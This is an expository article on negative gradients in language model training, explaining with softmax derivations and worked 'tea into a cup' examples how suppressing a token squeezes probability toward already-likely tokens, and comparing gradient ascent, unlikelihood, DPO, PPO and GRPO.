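# Negative gradients in language model training and why suppressing tokens can degrade outputs

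## How training raises and lowers token probabilities

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Most of its training raises the probability of text that people have written. Later stages often also lower the probability of a word, passage or whole answer that the model should not produce. Researchers call such a step a negative gradient, or a negative update. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists uses that include removing private or copyrighted material, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning.

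Training a model to make a token less likely also makes other tokens more likely, because probabilities sum to one. Those other tokens are not always good ones. Some models trained this way have become less likely to give the answers their trainers wanted, and some have ended up repeating a single word.

### Logits and softmax

Language models read and write text in tokens. A token may be a word, a fragment such as "un" or "der", or a single character, as *Context Collapse* (2026) sets out, and a model's vocabulary usually holds tens of thousands of them or more. Given the tokens so far (the context), the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a longer text is the product of these next-token probabilities:

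p(x₁, …, x_L) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_L | x₁, …, x_{L−1})

The model generates text by picking one token from the distribution, appending it to the context, and repeating. Training on a 200-token response therefore means training on 200 next-token predictions, each in its own context.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, describe the machinery in two parts. A neural network turns the context into a list of numbers h, the hidden embedding. A matrix W, with one row for each token, then turns h into raw scores: the score of token j is the product of row j with h. These scores are the logits, written z. The softmax function converts them into probabilities:

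p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The exponential keeps every token's probability above zero. Because the denominator sums over all the tokens, raising one token's logit alone lowers the probability of every other token. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged, because only the differences between logits matter.

### A positive update

Ordinary training minimises the negative log-likelihood. For a context in which the training text continues with token y, this loss is −log p_y. It is zero when the model gives y a probability of one, and it grows without limit as p_y approaches zero. Substituting the softmax gives

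−log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_k exp(z_k)

and differentiating with respect to each logit gives a short result. For every token j other than y the derivative is p_j. For y itself it is p_y − 1. Stacked into one vector, the gradient is p − e_y, where e_y has a one in the position of y and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a step with learning rate η raises the logit of y by η(1 − p_y) and lowers every other logit by η times that token's own probability.

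Take a toy vocabulary of three tokens and the context "She poured the tea into a". Suppose the logits are 2 for "cup", 1 for "mug" and 0 for "hat", and the training text continues with "mug". One step with η = 1, applied directly to the logits, does this:

| Token | Logit before | Probability before | Gradient (p − e_y) | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 2.000 | 0.665 | +0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
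| mug | 1.000 | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| hat | 0.000 | 0.090 | +0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

The loss falls from 1.41 to 0.60. Nearly all of the probability that "mug" gains comes from "cup", which started with the highest probability, while the probability of "hat" barely changes. A second step would be smaller because the gradient on "mug" has shrunk from −0.755 to −0.449. The steps approach zero as the probability of "mug" approaches one.

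Unlike in the example, real training changes the logits indirectly, by updating the matrix W and the weights inside the network. The same weights produce the logits for every other context, so an update made for one context also affects others.

### Reversing the sign

The obvious way to make a token s less likely is to flip the sign of the loss and minimise log p_s. The gradient with respect to the logits becomes e_s − p, so a gradient descent step lowers the logit of s and raises every other logit.

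The two updates have opposite signs, but a positive update tells the model much more about what to learn. Its vector, e_y − p, points from the model's current distribution to the one in which y has all the probability, and is zero once the model gets there. A negative update specifies which token should lose probability but not which tokens should gain it. If the trainer suppresses "hat" in the tea example, the model could end up with "cup" at 0.73 and "mug" at 0.27, or the reverse, or all the probability on one of them. With a real vocabulary, the probability can go to tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense in the context. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) describes the contrast as teaching a model "what to do" and "what not to do". Wang and colleagues argue that theory has lagged behind practice here partly because the standard negative objective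 has no lower bound and specifies no target, which makes it hard to apply the usual tools for analysing what a model learns.

When training lowers a token's probability, the softmax and the model's existing probabilities determine where the lost probability goes, and neither depends on which replacement would be good.

### Four uses of negative updates

The modern line of work starts with unlikelihood training, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues introduced in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) to reduce repetition. When their baseline model always chose its most probable next token, 43% of the short token sequences in its continuations were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. They kept the ordinary loss on the correct token and added a penalty on tokens that had already appeared in the context. The penalty shrinks as the probability of the penalized token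 falls. Repetition fell, and the model predicted held-out text about as well as before. The paper acknowledges earlier related methods, including the structured perceptron and a 2019 method by He and Glass for preventing malicious replies in dialogue models.

Unlearning means making a trained model forget particular text, such as someone's home address, without retraining it from scratch. In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) negated the usual training objective on the passages they wanted the model to forget and changed nothing else. This is called gradient ascent because it raises the loss that training normally lowers. They counted a passage as forgotten once the model could reproduce it no better than text it had never seen.

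Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers. For a prompt x, a person or another model has marked one response as preferred (y⁺) and one as rejected (y⁻). Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model on such judgements and then ran reinforcement learning against it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss on the pairs could do the job:

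L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log( p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Here p_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between zero and one, and β sets how strongly the loss ties the model to that copy. The gradient splits into a positive update on y⁺ and a negative update on y⁻, both multiplied by the same weight. The weight is large while the model ranks the pair wrongly and shrinks once it separates the two well. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, it can decrease while both become less likely, provided the log-probability of y⁻ falls faster. And since the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, the negative update applies to every token of y⁻, including the ordinary ones.

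Policy-gradient methods are the most widely used reinforcement learning methods for language models. They sample answers from the model (the "policy"), score them with a reward, and make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The advantage A measures how much better or worse a token or answer did than expected. The basic estimator multiplies the gradient of the log-probability by A, so a sample with a positive advantage gets a positive update and a sample with a negative advantage gets a negative one, each scaled by the size of A.

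Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), is designed to limit how far each round of updates pushes a sample's probability. It alternates between collecting samples and making several passes of updates over them, and it tracks the ratio between each sample's current probability and its probability at the time of sampling. With the paper's suggested setting, a bad sample stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has dropped below 80% of where it started. The next round of sampling resets the baseline, so the total fall can be much larger. On seven simulated robotics tasks, the method averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it, on a scale where a random policy scores zero and the best result scores one.

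PPO normally estimates its advantages with a second network, about as large as the model, that predicts the reward to expect. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems, does without it. The model answers the same question several times, 64 times in that work, and the advantage of answer i is its reward compared with the rest of the group:

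A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

In the basic version of GRPO, every token in an answer receives the answer's advantage. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so GRPO pushes down as hard in total as it pushes up. A wrong answer may contain nine correct steps and one mistake, and all ten steps get the same negative weight.

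### On-policy and off-policy text

Training is on-policy when the text is freshly sampled from the current model, and off-policy when it comes from a person, another model, or an older version of the same model. This matters for negative updates because a model tends to sample text to which it assigns high probability, so on-policy training mostly suppresses tokens that had a fair amount of probability. Ren and Sutherland point out that responses from a fixed dataset, both preferred and rejected, often already have low probability under the model.

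Wang and colleagues classify DPO as off-policy and PPO and GRPO as on-policy. This is the common usage, but the labels describe the data more than the algorithm. DPO can train on pairs the model has just generated. PPO's samples become slightly off-policy as it makes repeated passes over them, whereas the GRPO runs in *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of samples. Unlearning is an exception to the usual link between off-policy text and low probability. The passages that Jang and colleagues removed were off-policy because the model had not written them, but it gave them high probability because it had memorised them.

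### Why the harm is puzzling

Lowering the probability of an unwanted token sometimes does little harm, as one might expect when thousands of other tokens remain. Unlikelihood training has succeeded in reducing repetition, and Jang and colleagues found little or no loss of general ability in their larger models after gradient ascent on a few passages. In one case, a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, rose from 57.4% to 67.5%. But training the models to forget many passages at once did substantial damage.

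Other results are much worse. Rafailov and colleagues tried a simplified alternative to DPO that raised log p(y⁺) and lowered log p(y⁻) without the shrinking weight. They called it "unlikelihood", but its penalty on y⁻ was plain log-probability, which doesn't fade. Asked to summarise a Reddit post about a relationship, the resulting model wrote "girl" and then "when", dozens of times in a row. In the reinforcement learning experiments of *DISPO* (2026), too strong a penalty on wrong tokens that were already unlikely drove answer length towards zero and reduced accuracy.

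DPO's weight does not remove the problem either. Razin and colleagues trained a small model, OLMo-1B, on one prompt at a time, with "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one. Each answer was a single token, so response length could not complicate the result. Averaged over ten runs, the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to a low of 0.01, although the training was meant to raise it. "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

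Ren and Sutherland saw the same thing when they tracked the preferred response, the rejected response and a range of similar responses during DPO. All of them became less likely. They found that most of the lost probability moves to whichever output was already the most likely, and they named this the squeezing effect.

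## Where the probability goes when one token is pushed down

The squeezing effect comes out of a short calculation. For gradient ascent on a token s, the gradient with respect to the logits is e_s − p, so a step of size η changes them by

Δz_s = −η(1 − p_s)

Δz_j = +η p_j for every competitor j

When a gradient step lowers the logit of the suppressed token s, the logits of the other tokens rise by the same total amount, each in proportion to the token's current probability. *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) derives the same step for reinforcement learning, where the step scales with the size of the advantage and lowers the logit of s when the advantage is negative.

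Every competitor's logit goes up, but that does not mean every competitor's probability does. The new probabilities are

p_j′ = p_j exp(η p_j) / Z for every competitor j

p_s′ = p_s exp(−η(1 − p_s)) / Z

where Z is the sum of the numerators over all tokens. For two competitors i and j, Z cancels:

p_i′ / p_j′ = (p_i / p_j) · exp(η(p_i − p_j))

When one token is pushed down, the likelier of any two competing tokens increases its lead over the other. A competitor's logit can rise while its probability falls, because the logit of a likelier competitor has risen more.

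Lowering the logit of s alone would not cause squeezing, which comes entirely from the η p_j terms. In *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) analyze what happens when one logit changes and the rest stay fixed. Every competitor's probability rises by the same percentage, so the competitors' shares q_j don't change. They describe this result as agreeing with Ren and Sutherland, but it covers the case without squeezing.

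The gradient contains those terms because a softmax probability can be lowered by enlarging its denominator as well as by shrinking its numerator, as Ren (2025) points out in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*. Raising the logit of a likely token enlarges the denominator most. A small rise in z_j lowers log p_s by p_j times that rise, and a gradient step changes each logit in proportion to its effect on the loss.

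*Beyond the Sampled Token* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion from the GRPO objective, that if s is not the most likely token, the most likely token gets the largest logit rise. The paper writes the rise in token j's logit as proportional to p_s · p_j, but the objective also divides p_s by its value at the time of sampling. For a fresh sample these two values cancel, so the rise is not negligible even when s is very unlikely.

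### A worked example

This example uses the context "She poured the tea into a" again, now with five possible continuations, and applies one step with η = 1 directly to the logits. The last column shows the result of lowering only the logit of "hat", by the same 0.99 as in the full step.

| Token | Before | Suppress "hat" | Suppress "mug" | Suppress "cup" | Lower only the logit of "hat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
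| cup | 0.600 | 0.696 | 0.796 | 0.454 | 0.604 |
| mug | 0.250 | 0.204 | 0.086 | 0.363 | 0.252 |
| pot | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.080 | 0.125 | 0.101 |
| bowl | 0.040 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.047 | 0.040 |
| hat | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

Suppressing "hat" raises the probability of "cup" by 0.096, although "hat" loses less than 0.008. The other 0.089 comes from "mug", "pot" and "bowl", which are all sensible places to pour tea. When only the logit of "hat" falls, "cup" gains 0.004 and no other token loses probability.

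Suppressing "cup" is much closer to what a trainer would expect, since all four competitors gain probability. But "mug" gains more than its proportional share. It had 62.5% of the competitors' combined probability and receives 77% of what "cup" loses.

Readers are most likely to guess wrong about the "mug" column. "Mug" is a fairly likely token, with a quarter of the probability, yet suppressing it raises "cup" to 0.80 and lowers the probability of every other token.

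### What Ren and Sutherland prove

Ren and Sutherland study the effect in logistic regression, a model with a single trained layer. The feature vector h stays fixed and training changes only the matrix W. One step with learning rate η then moves the logits by the amounts above, multiplied by the squared length of h. A longer feature vector has the same effect as a higher learning rate, so from here on η stands for the learning rate times the squared length of h.

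Their lemma concerns the ratio of new to old probability, α_i = p_i′ / p_i. Written with probabilities in place of logits, it is

1/α_i = Σ_k p_k β_k

When i is a competitor of s, β_s = exp(η(p_s − p_i − 1)) and β_k = exp(η(p_k − p_i)) for every other k. When i is s itself, β_s = 1 and β_k = exp(η(1 + p_k − p_s)) for every other k. In both cases, 1/α_i is a weighted average of the β's, so token i gains probability when that average is below one.

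Two guarantees follow, for any distribution and any step size:

- The probability of s falls. Its own β is one and all the others are above one, so the average is above one.
- The probability of the likeliest competitor rises. No other competitor has a higher probability, so their β's are at most one, and β_s is always below one.

Ren and Sutherland's proof shows that the likeliest competitor gains probability, but it doesn't establish their further claim that the lost probability is "largely" squeezed into that token. How much the token gains depends on the distribution. They prove that if all V tokens start out equally likely, every competitor gains the same amount, with α = V / (V − 1 + exp(−η)).

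Language models rarely produce a near-uniform distribution. Ren and Sutherland use an approximation to argue that when one competitor has nearly all the probability, every other token's probability falls, because that competitor's β is above one and dominates the average for each of them. These losses are large in proportion but small in absolute terms. With probabilities of 0.99, 0.009 and 0.001, suppressing the last token at η = 1 reduces the middle token's probability by 62%, while the top token gains less than 0.007. The proportional loss still matters, because a 62% loss at one position cuts the probability of the whole response by 62%.

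The remaining statements are tendencies. When the distribution is only slightly uneven, likelier tokens tend to gain and less likely ones tend to lose. Squeezing also tends to get worse as p_s gets smaller, with the top competitor gaining more and the others losing more. The tea example supports only the claim about the others. "Pot" falls further when the trainer suppresses "hat" than when the trainer suppresses "mug", and the competitors other than "cup" lose 0.089 in total rather than 0.032. But "cup" gains less when the trainer suppresses "hat", 0.096 rather than 0.196, because "hat" had less probability to lose than "mug".

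Ren and Sutherland also argue, less formally, that larger steps amplify these effects. Part of this can be proved from the exact formula, which shows that competitor i gains probability when p_i is greater than (log Z)/η. Since log Z is a convex function of η and equals zero at η = 0, this cutoff never falls as the step grows. A competitor that loses probability in a small step will therefore also lose it in a larger one, and in a large enough step only the likeliest competitor gains. For example, suppressing "cup" with η = 5 raises the probability of "mug" to 0.74 and leaves that of "hat" slightly below where it started.

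### Peak and valley tokens

For small steps the cutoff has a much simpler form, which YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, derive. To first order, a token's probability rises when its logit rises by more than the average logit does, with each token weighted by its probability. After a negative update on s that average change is η(C(p) − p_s), where

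C(p) = Σ_k p_k²

is the sum of the squared probabilities. Subtracting it from competitor i's own change, η p_i, gives

Δp_i ≈ η p_i (p_i + p_s − C(p))

So competitor i gains probability exactly when p_i + p_s exceeds C(p). The probability of s changes by −η p_s (1 − 2p_s + C(p)), which is always negative.

C(p) is the chance that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token, so *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) calls it the collision probability. It ranges from 1/V for a uniform distribution up to one. It is also the average probability of a token sampled from the model, which makes it a natural threshold. YSS and colleagues call s a peak token if p_s is at least C(p) and a valley token if it is lower.

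Suppressing a peak token raises the probability of every competitor, because p_s is at least C(p) and every p_i is above zero. Suppressing a valley token lowers the probability of every competitor whose p_i is below C(p) − p_s. With a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, there will nearly always be many such competitors.

In the tea example, C(p) is 0.434, so "cup" is the only peak, and "mug" is a valley even though its probability is 25%. This threshold depends on the distribution. If ten tokens had 10% each, C(p) would be 0.1 and all ten would count as peaks. The most likely token is always a peak, and the least likely one is always a valley unless the distribution is uniform.

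Within a given distribution, a smaller p_s raises the cutoff C(p) − p_s, so more competitors can fall below it. The update also gets larger, even though there is less probability left to remove. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives the length of the whole vector of logit changes as η√(1 − 2p_s + C(p)), which at η = 1 is 1.19 for "hat" and 0.48 for "cup".

Positive updates follow the same rule with the signs reversed, so they can also raise tokens that weren't rewarded. Rewarding "hat" lowers "cup" but raises "mug", "pot" and "bowl", because each of their probabilities plus that of "hat" is below 0.434.

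All of this is a first-order approximation, and η = 1 is too large for the amounts to be accurate. The approximation gets the direction right for every token in the table, but it predicts that "hat" will lose 0.014, which is more probability than it has. Wang, Xie and colleagues argue that the error is negligible in practice because learning rates are around 10⁻⁶. But a small learning rate doesn't guarantee a small error, because it applies to the weights, and the resulting change in the logits also depends on the length of the feature vectors and on how many updates push in the same direction.

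### What happens to entropy

Entropy, H(p) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k, measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one token has everything and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Squeezing should lower it, and in the first half of 2026 three groups derived the same first-order formula for how much. With S_k = p_k(H + log p_k), a negative update on s changes the entropy by

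ΔH ≈ η (S_s − Σ_k p_k S_k)

Wang, Xie and colleagues published it first, followed by Zhang and colleagues and YSS and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues show that the sum on the right is never negative, because it equals the covariance between a token's probability and its log-probability. S_s is negative whenever p_s is below exp(−H). Suppressing a token below that threshold must therefore lower the entropy, to first order. YSS and colleagues prove more generally that suppressing any valley token with a small step never raises the entropy. They also prove that suppressing the single most likely token never lowers it.

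Suppressing a peak token is not guaranteed to raise entropy unless that token is the most likely one. YSS and colleagues give the example (0.14, 0.46, 0.40), with the last token as s. C(p) is about 0.391, so s is a peak and both competitors gain. But the token at 0.46 gains about ten times as much as the token at 0.14, and the entropy falls. They consider such cases rare in practice. Peng and colleagues use rank instead, treating only the top token as one whose suppression can flatten the distribution. Their criterion is safer for entropy because the increase is proven only for the top token.

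In the tea example, entropy starts at 1.06. Suppressing "hat" lowers it to 0.87 and suppressing "mug" lowers it to 0.74, while suppressing "cup" raises it to 1.18.

Wang, Xie and colleagues show that if the model samples s from its own current distribution, the expected first-order change in entropy is zero, which helps explain why the source of the text matters so much. This is because the vector p − e_s averages to zero over such samples, so penalising every sampled token equally would, on average, leave the logits unchanged. The squeezing caused by valley tokens and the flattening caused by peak tokens cancel. A fixed dataset of responses that are unlikely under the model contains too few peak tokens for this to happen. On-policy training doesn't get the full cancellation either, because it penalises some tokens and rewards others, and which ones it penalises may well depend on how likely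 they were.

Zhang and colleagues tested the formula outside toy examples by comparing its predictions with the entropy changes they measured during reinforcement learning on language models. The predictions closely matched the measurements. A small fraction of updates accounted for much of the total effect.

### Repeated steps

A token that starts as a peak need not stay one. Suppose the trainer keeps suppressing "cup", with η = 1 each time:

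| Token | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.600 | 0.454 | 0.267 | 0.102 |
| mug | 0.250 | 0.363 | 0.528 | 0.714 |
| pot | 0.100 | 0.125 | 0.143 | 0.132 |
| bowl | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
| hat | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.009 |
| Entropy | 1.06 | 1.18 | 1.17 | 0.92 |

After two steps, "cup" is at 0.267, below C(p) at 0.373, so it has become a valley. The third step takes probability from "pot", "bowl" and "hat" as well, and all of it goes to "mug". The first step alone would wrongly suggest that the update spreads probability among the other tokens.

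Suppression doesn't stop once it has succeeded, either. When p_s is close to zero, the change for each competitor is approximately

Δp_i ≈ η p_i (p_i − C(p))

and s has dropped out of the formula. The gradient of log p_s goes on raising the likeliest competitor at full strength even though there is almost nothing left to suppress. (A penalty that fades as p_s falls behaves differently.) It also hardly matters which unlikely token the trainer picks. Suppressing "hat", "xylophone" or a stray punctuation mark in this context would change the other tokens in nearly the same way, so the effects of many such updates add up.

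The alternative that the model already favoured gains the most probability. In the tea example this is harmless at first, since "cup" and "mug" are both good answers. Ren and Sutherland note that the most likely tokens may not form a response that anyone prefers, and that squeezing only reinforces the model's earlier predictions.

### The simulations

Ren and Sutherland checked their analysis on a logistic regression with 50 classes, five input features and a learning rate of 0.5. They compared the distributions before and after each step.

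The first test used a nearly flat distribution over 50 classes, each with a probability of around 0.02. A negative update on class 42 sharply lowered its probability and raised that of the other 49 classes equally. The second test used weights that gave classes 5 to 11 fairly high probabilities and the rest low ones. Suppressing class 11, the most likely, moved its probability mainly to classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. This matches the C(p) rule, which predicts that when a distribution is peaked, all the other classes gain probability, but unlikely ones gain very little.

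The next update used the same weights but suppressed class 42, which had a probability of only about 10⁻⁵. The probability of class 11 rose a great deal, and all the others fell heavily, including those of classes 6, 9 and 10, which had been among those that gained the most when the update suppressed class 11.

The pattern was more pronounced with 1,000 classes. Ren and Sutherland therefore expect a non-negligible effect in language models, whose vocabularies usually exceed 50,000 tokens, even at small learning rates. This extrapolation is the weakest part of the exercise, because the comparison does not isolate the number of classes. They suspect that the longer feature vector in the 1,000-class runs made the effective step larger. The vocabulary size V also does not appear in the first-order rule, so a bigger vocabulary matters only through the shape of the distribution, for instance by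 adding a long tail of very unlikely tokens for a dataset to suppress.

Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, repeated these experiments and also report extreme squeezing when the update targets an unlikely class. But they write that the update then "effectively freezes", and give a Δ_max of about 3 × 10⁻⁶. This seems inconsistent with the large rise of class 11 in the original experiments. Both results could be right if the top class in the repeat already had almost all the probability and so had almost nothing left to gain. The damage would then appear in the other classes' proportional losses but not in the absolute changes.

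### What the simple model leaves out

So far there has been one context, one token to suppress and no positive update. Preference training and reinforcement learning use both signs, and this can change the result completely. Suppose a trainer suppresses s and reinforces y in the same context with equal strength. The two logit changes are η(p − e_s) and η(e_y − p), and they add up to

Δz = η(e_y − e_s)

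The p terms cancel, so only two logits move, all the other tokens keep their relative probabilities, and no squeezing occurs. Ren works through this case and points out that it seems to contradict what happens in DPO, where squeezing persists.

Part of the answer is that two responses to the same prompt share a context only up to the first token where they differ. After that, the positive updates apply in one set of contexts and the negative updates in another, so they can no longer cancel exactly.

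Ren tested this with a small model that predicts each token from the one before it. The vocabulary had 16 tokens, each with a fixed random feature vector, and the training sequences were uniformly random, so the data favored no token. Training on positive sequences alone made the predictions flatter. Adding negative sequences of the same length, with equal strength, made them more peaked, although the most likely token could change during training. Ren summarizes this as "Positive gradients scatter, negative gradients unite." Positive updates raise the probability of different tokens, whereas negative updates on different tokens all shift probability towards whichever token is currently most likely.

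The more serious limitation of this section's simple model is that it holds the feature vector h fixed, while real training changes h along with W. In the OLMo-1B experiment by Razin and colleagues, "No" and "Never" were single-token answers to the same prompt. Because the contexts matched perfectly, the model predicts no squeezing and a rise in the probability of "No", but "No" became far less likely. The cause must involve something the model holds fixed, and h is the obvious candidate.

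Ren defends the simplification by arguing that features often change slowly during fine-tuning, but is less confident about training in which they change a lot. The analysis also leaves out the attention mechanism, through which a language model combines information from different parts of its context. The softmax calculation is exact for any given change in the logits, but it can't determine how the logits will change after an update to a network that shares its weights across every context.

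## Unbounded and bounded penalties on a token

A trainer who wants token s to become less likely can minimise log p_s, which is gradient ascent, or the unlikelihood loss −log(1 − p_s). Log p_s has no lower bound, so training can always reduce it further by pushing p_s closer to zero. The unlikelihood loss can't go below zero, although it grows without limit as p_s approaches one. When p_s is 0.01, the unlikelihood loss is about 0.01, so further training can reduce it by no more than that.

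For a single token in a single context, a bounded loss only delays the squeezing effect. Bounded and unbounded losses differ more when ordinary likelihood training runs alongside them.

### One direction, different weights

Take any penalty f(p_s) that depends only on the probability of s and increases with it. When the logit of s rises slightly, p_s rises by p_s(1 − p_s) times that amount. When the logit of competitor j rises, p_s falls by p_s p_j times that amount. The chain rule then gives a gradient descent step of

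Δz_s = −η f′(p_s) p_s (1 − p_s)

Δz_j = +η f′(p_s) p_s p_j for every competitor j

Since p_j = (1 − p_s) q_j, the two lines have a common factor, and the whole step is

Δz = η w(p_s) (q − e_s), where w(p_s) = f′(p_s) p_s (1 − p_s)

Here q is the vector of the competitors' shares, with a zero in the position of s. The direction q − e_s lowers the logit of s by one unit and raises the competitors' logits by one unit in total, split according to their shares. The choice of penalty affects only the weight w. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025) and *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) have the same result for losses that raise the probability of a target token.

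| Penalty | Weight w | p_s = 0.99 | p_s = 0.5 | p_s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p_s | 1 − p_s | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| −log(1 − p_s) | p_s | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| p_s | p_s(1 − p_s) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

The first two rows mirror each other around a token probability of 0.5. Unlikelihood penalizes a token more strongly than gradient ascent above that probability and less strongly below it. Gradient ascent hardly moves a token whose probability is close to 1 and pushes hardest on tokens that are already very unlikely.

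The third row comes up in reinforcement learning. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) study a loss that penalises the probability of each token in a wrong answer, not its logarithm. They point out that updates are small when the model is very confident, so common grammatical constructions survive even when they appear in wrong answers. They extend this analysis to PPO and GRPO, but those methods divide by the probability at sampling, so for fresh samples their weight is 1 − p_s, the same as for log p_s. The point about confident tokens still holds, since both weights are about 0.01 at p_s = 0.99. At p_s = 0.01 the weights differ by a factor of 100, but the average updates agree because the model samples such a token only once in 100 tries.

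### The same path at different speeds

Suppose there is one context, training can move each logit freely, the optimiser is plain gradient descent with very small steps, and the penalty is the only loss. Let τ be the distance by which the logit of s has fallen so far. Whatever the penalty, when the logit of s falls by a further dτ, competitor j's logit rises by q_j dτ. Two equations follow:

d log(q_i / q_j) = (q_i − q_j) dτ

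d log(p_s / (1 − p_s)) = −(1 + Σ_k q_k²) dτ

The weight w appears in neither equation. The first describes the squeezing effect for small steps, and its rate depends only on the competitors' current shares. In the second, p_s always falls as τ grows, so each value of p_s corresponds to exactly one value of τ. If gradient ascent and unlikelihood both reduce the probability of s to 0.001, they therefore produce the same probabilities for every other token too. The same is true of negative preference optimization, a later unlearning loss, when the text to forget is a single token. The C(p) rule from the previous section still holds, because a positive weight can't change which competitors gain and which lose.

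What boundedness changes is the speed. Once s is unlikely, log p_s has a weight close to one, so the logit of s falls by about η at every step, in a straight line. Under unlikelihood it falls by ηp_s, which shrinks as p_s does. After n steps

1/p_s ≈ 1/p_0 + cηn

where p_0 is the starting probability and c = 1 + Σ_k q_k², a number between one and two that changes slowly. The logit has then fallen by roughly (1/c) log(1 + c p_0 ηn), so its fall is logarithmic in time.

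In the tea example, one gradient ascent step on "hat" with η = 1 raised the probability of "cup" from 0.600 to 0.696. One unlikelihood step with the same η raises it only to about 0.601 and lowers "hat" from 0.0100 to 0.0099. The next table shows more of the small-step path, with training time measured as the learning rate times the number of steps.

| Probability of "hat" | "cup" under either penalty | Time under log p_s | Time under −log(1 − p_s) |
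|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 0.600 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.652 | 0.48 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.773 | 1.5 | about 580 |

By the last row, "hat" has lost 0.009 and "cup" has gained 0.173 under either loss, but unlikelihood takes nearly 400 times as long to get there. Unlikelihood, the bounded loss, is safer in the sense that a training run of ordinary length would never reach that row. However, it has no stopping point. The logit of s keeps falling, though more and more slowly, and with unlimited training the likeliest competitor would still end up with all the probability.

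Gradient ascent isn't always faster than unlikelihood. With a vocabulary of two tokens, both losses take a training time of about 54 to lower s from 0.99 to 0.01. Gradient ascent spends most of that time with s near 0.99, where its weight is tiny, while unlikelihood spends most of it with s near 0.01. Lowering s further to 0.0001 takes another 2.3 with gradient ascent and about 5,000 with unlikelihood.

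Each assumption matters. With large steps, for example, the paths separate a little. The single gradient ascent step left "hat" at 0.0024 and "cup" at 0.696. Unlikelihood needs over 200 steps to bring "hat" that low, and by then "cup" has reached 0.710. Unlikelihood has squeezed slightly more here because a single large step splits the whole rise according to the starting shares and does not account for the growth in the top token's share as the probabilities change.

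The choice of optimiser matters more. Most language model training uses Adam, which divides each weight's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients. If a fading penalty were the only loss, Adam would scale its shrinking gradients back up and undo some of the fading. Adam does this much less when other losses supply most of the gradient.

### Adding the likelihood term

In a context that the training text continues with token y, the token-level loss of Welleck and colleagues is

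−log p_y − α log(1 − p_s)

where α sets the strength of the penalty. They derive the step on the logits, which for η = 1 is

Δz_y = 1 − m p_y

Δz_s = −(1 + α) p_s

Δz_i = −m p_i for every other token i

with m = 1 − α p_s / (1 − p_s)

The number m reflects two opposing effects on the logit of each token that is neither correct nor penalised. The likelihood term lowers the logit by p_i. The penalty raises it by αp_s times the token's share of the probability outside the penalised token, which comes to α p_i p_s / (1 − p_s). The net effect is to lower the logit when p_s is below 1/(1 + α) and raise it when p_s is above that. With α = 1, m changes sign at p_s = 0.5.

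The table shows the logit changes in the tea example when "mug" is the correct next word and α = 1.

| Token | Probability | Likelihood only | Penalty on "pot" added | Penalty on "cup" added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cup | 0.600 | −0.600 | −0.533 | −1.200 |
| mug | 0.250 | +0.750 | +0.778 | +1.125 |
| pot | 0.100 | −0.100 | −0.200 | +0.050 |
| bowl | 0.040 | −0.040 | −0.036 | +0.020 |
| hat | 0.010 | −0.010 | −0.009 | +0.005 |

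When the penalised token is "pot", with a probability of 0.1, the logit of "cup" still falls far more than that of "bowl" or "hat". Among the tokens that are neither correct nor penalised, the likelier ones lose probability relative to the less likely ones, which is the reverse of squeezing. When the penalised token is "cup", with a probability of 0.6, the logits of the other incorrect tokens rise in proportion to their probabilities.

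If gradient ascent replaced unlikelihood, m would be 1 − α at every value of p_s. At α = 1 the bystanders' logits would not change, as in the cancellation that Ren works through. At any larger α, every negative update would squeeze them, however unlikely s had become. Under unlikelihood, the penalty fades as s becomes less likely, so the likelihood term dominates. The same-path result no longer holds once the likelihood term is added, because changing w now also changes the balance between the two terms and therefore the direction of the step.

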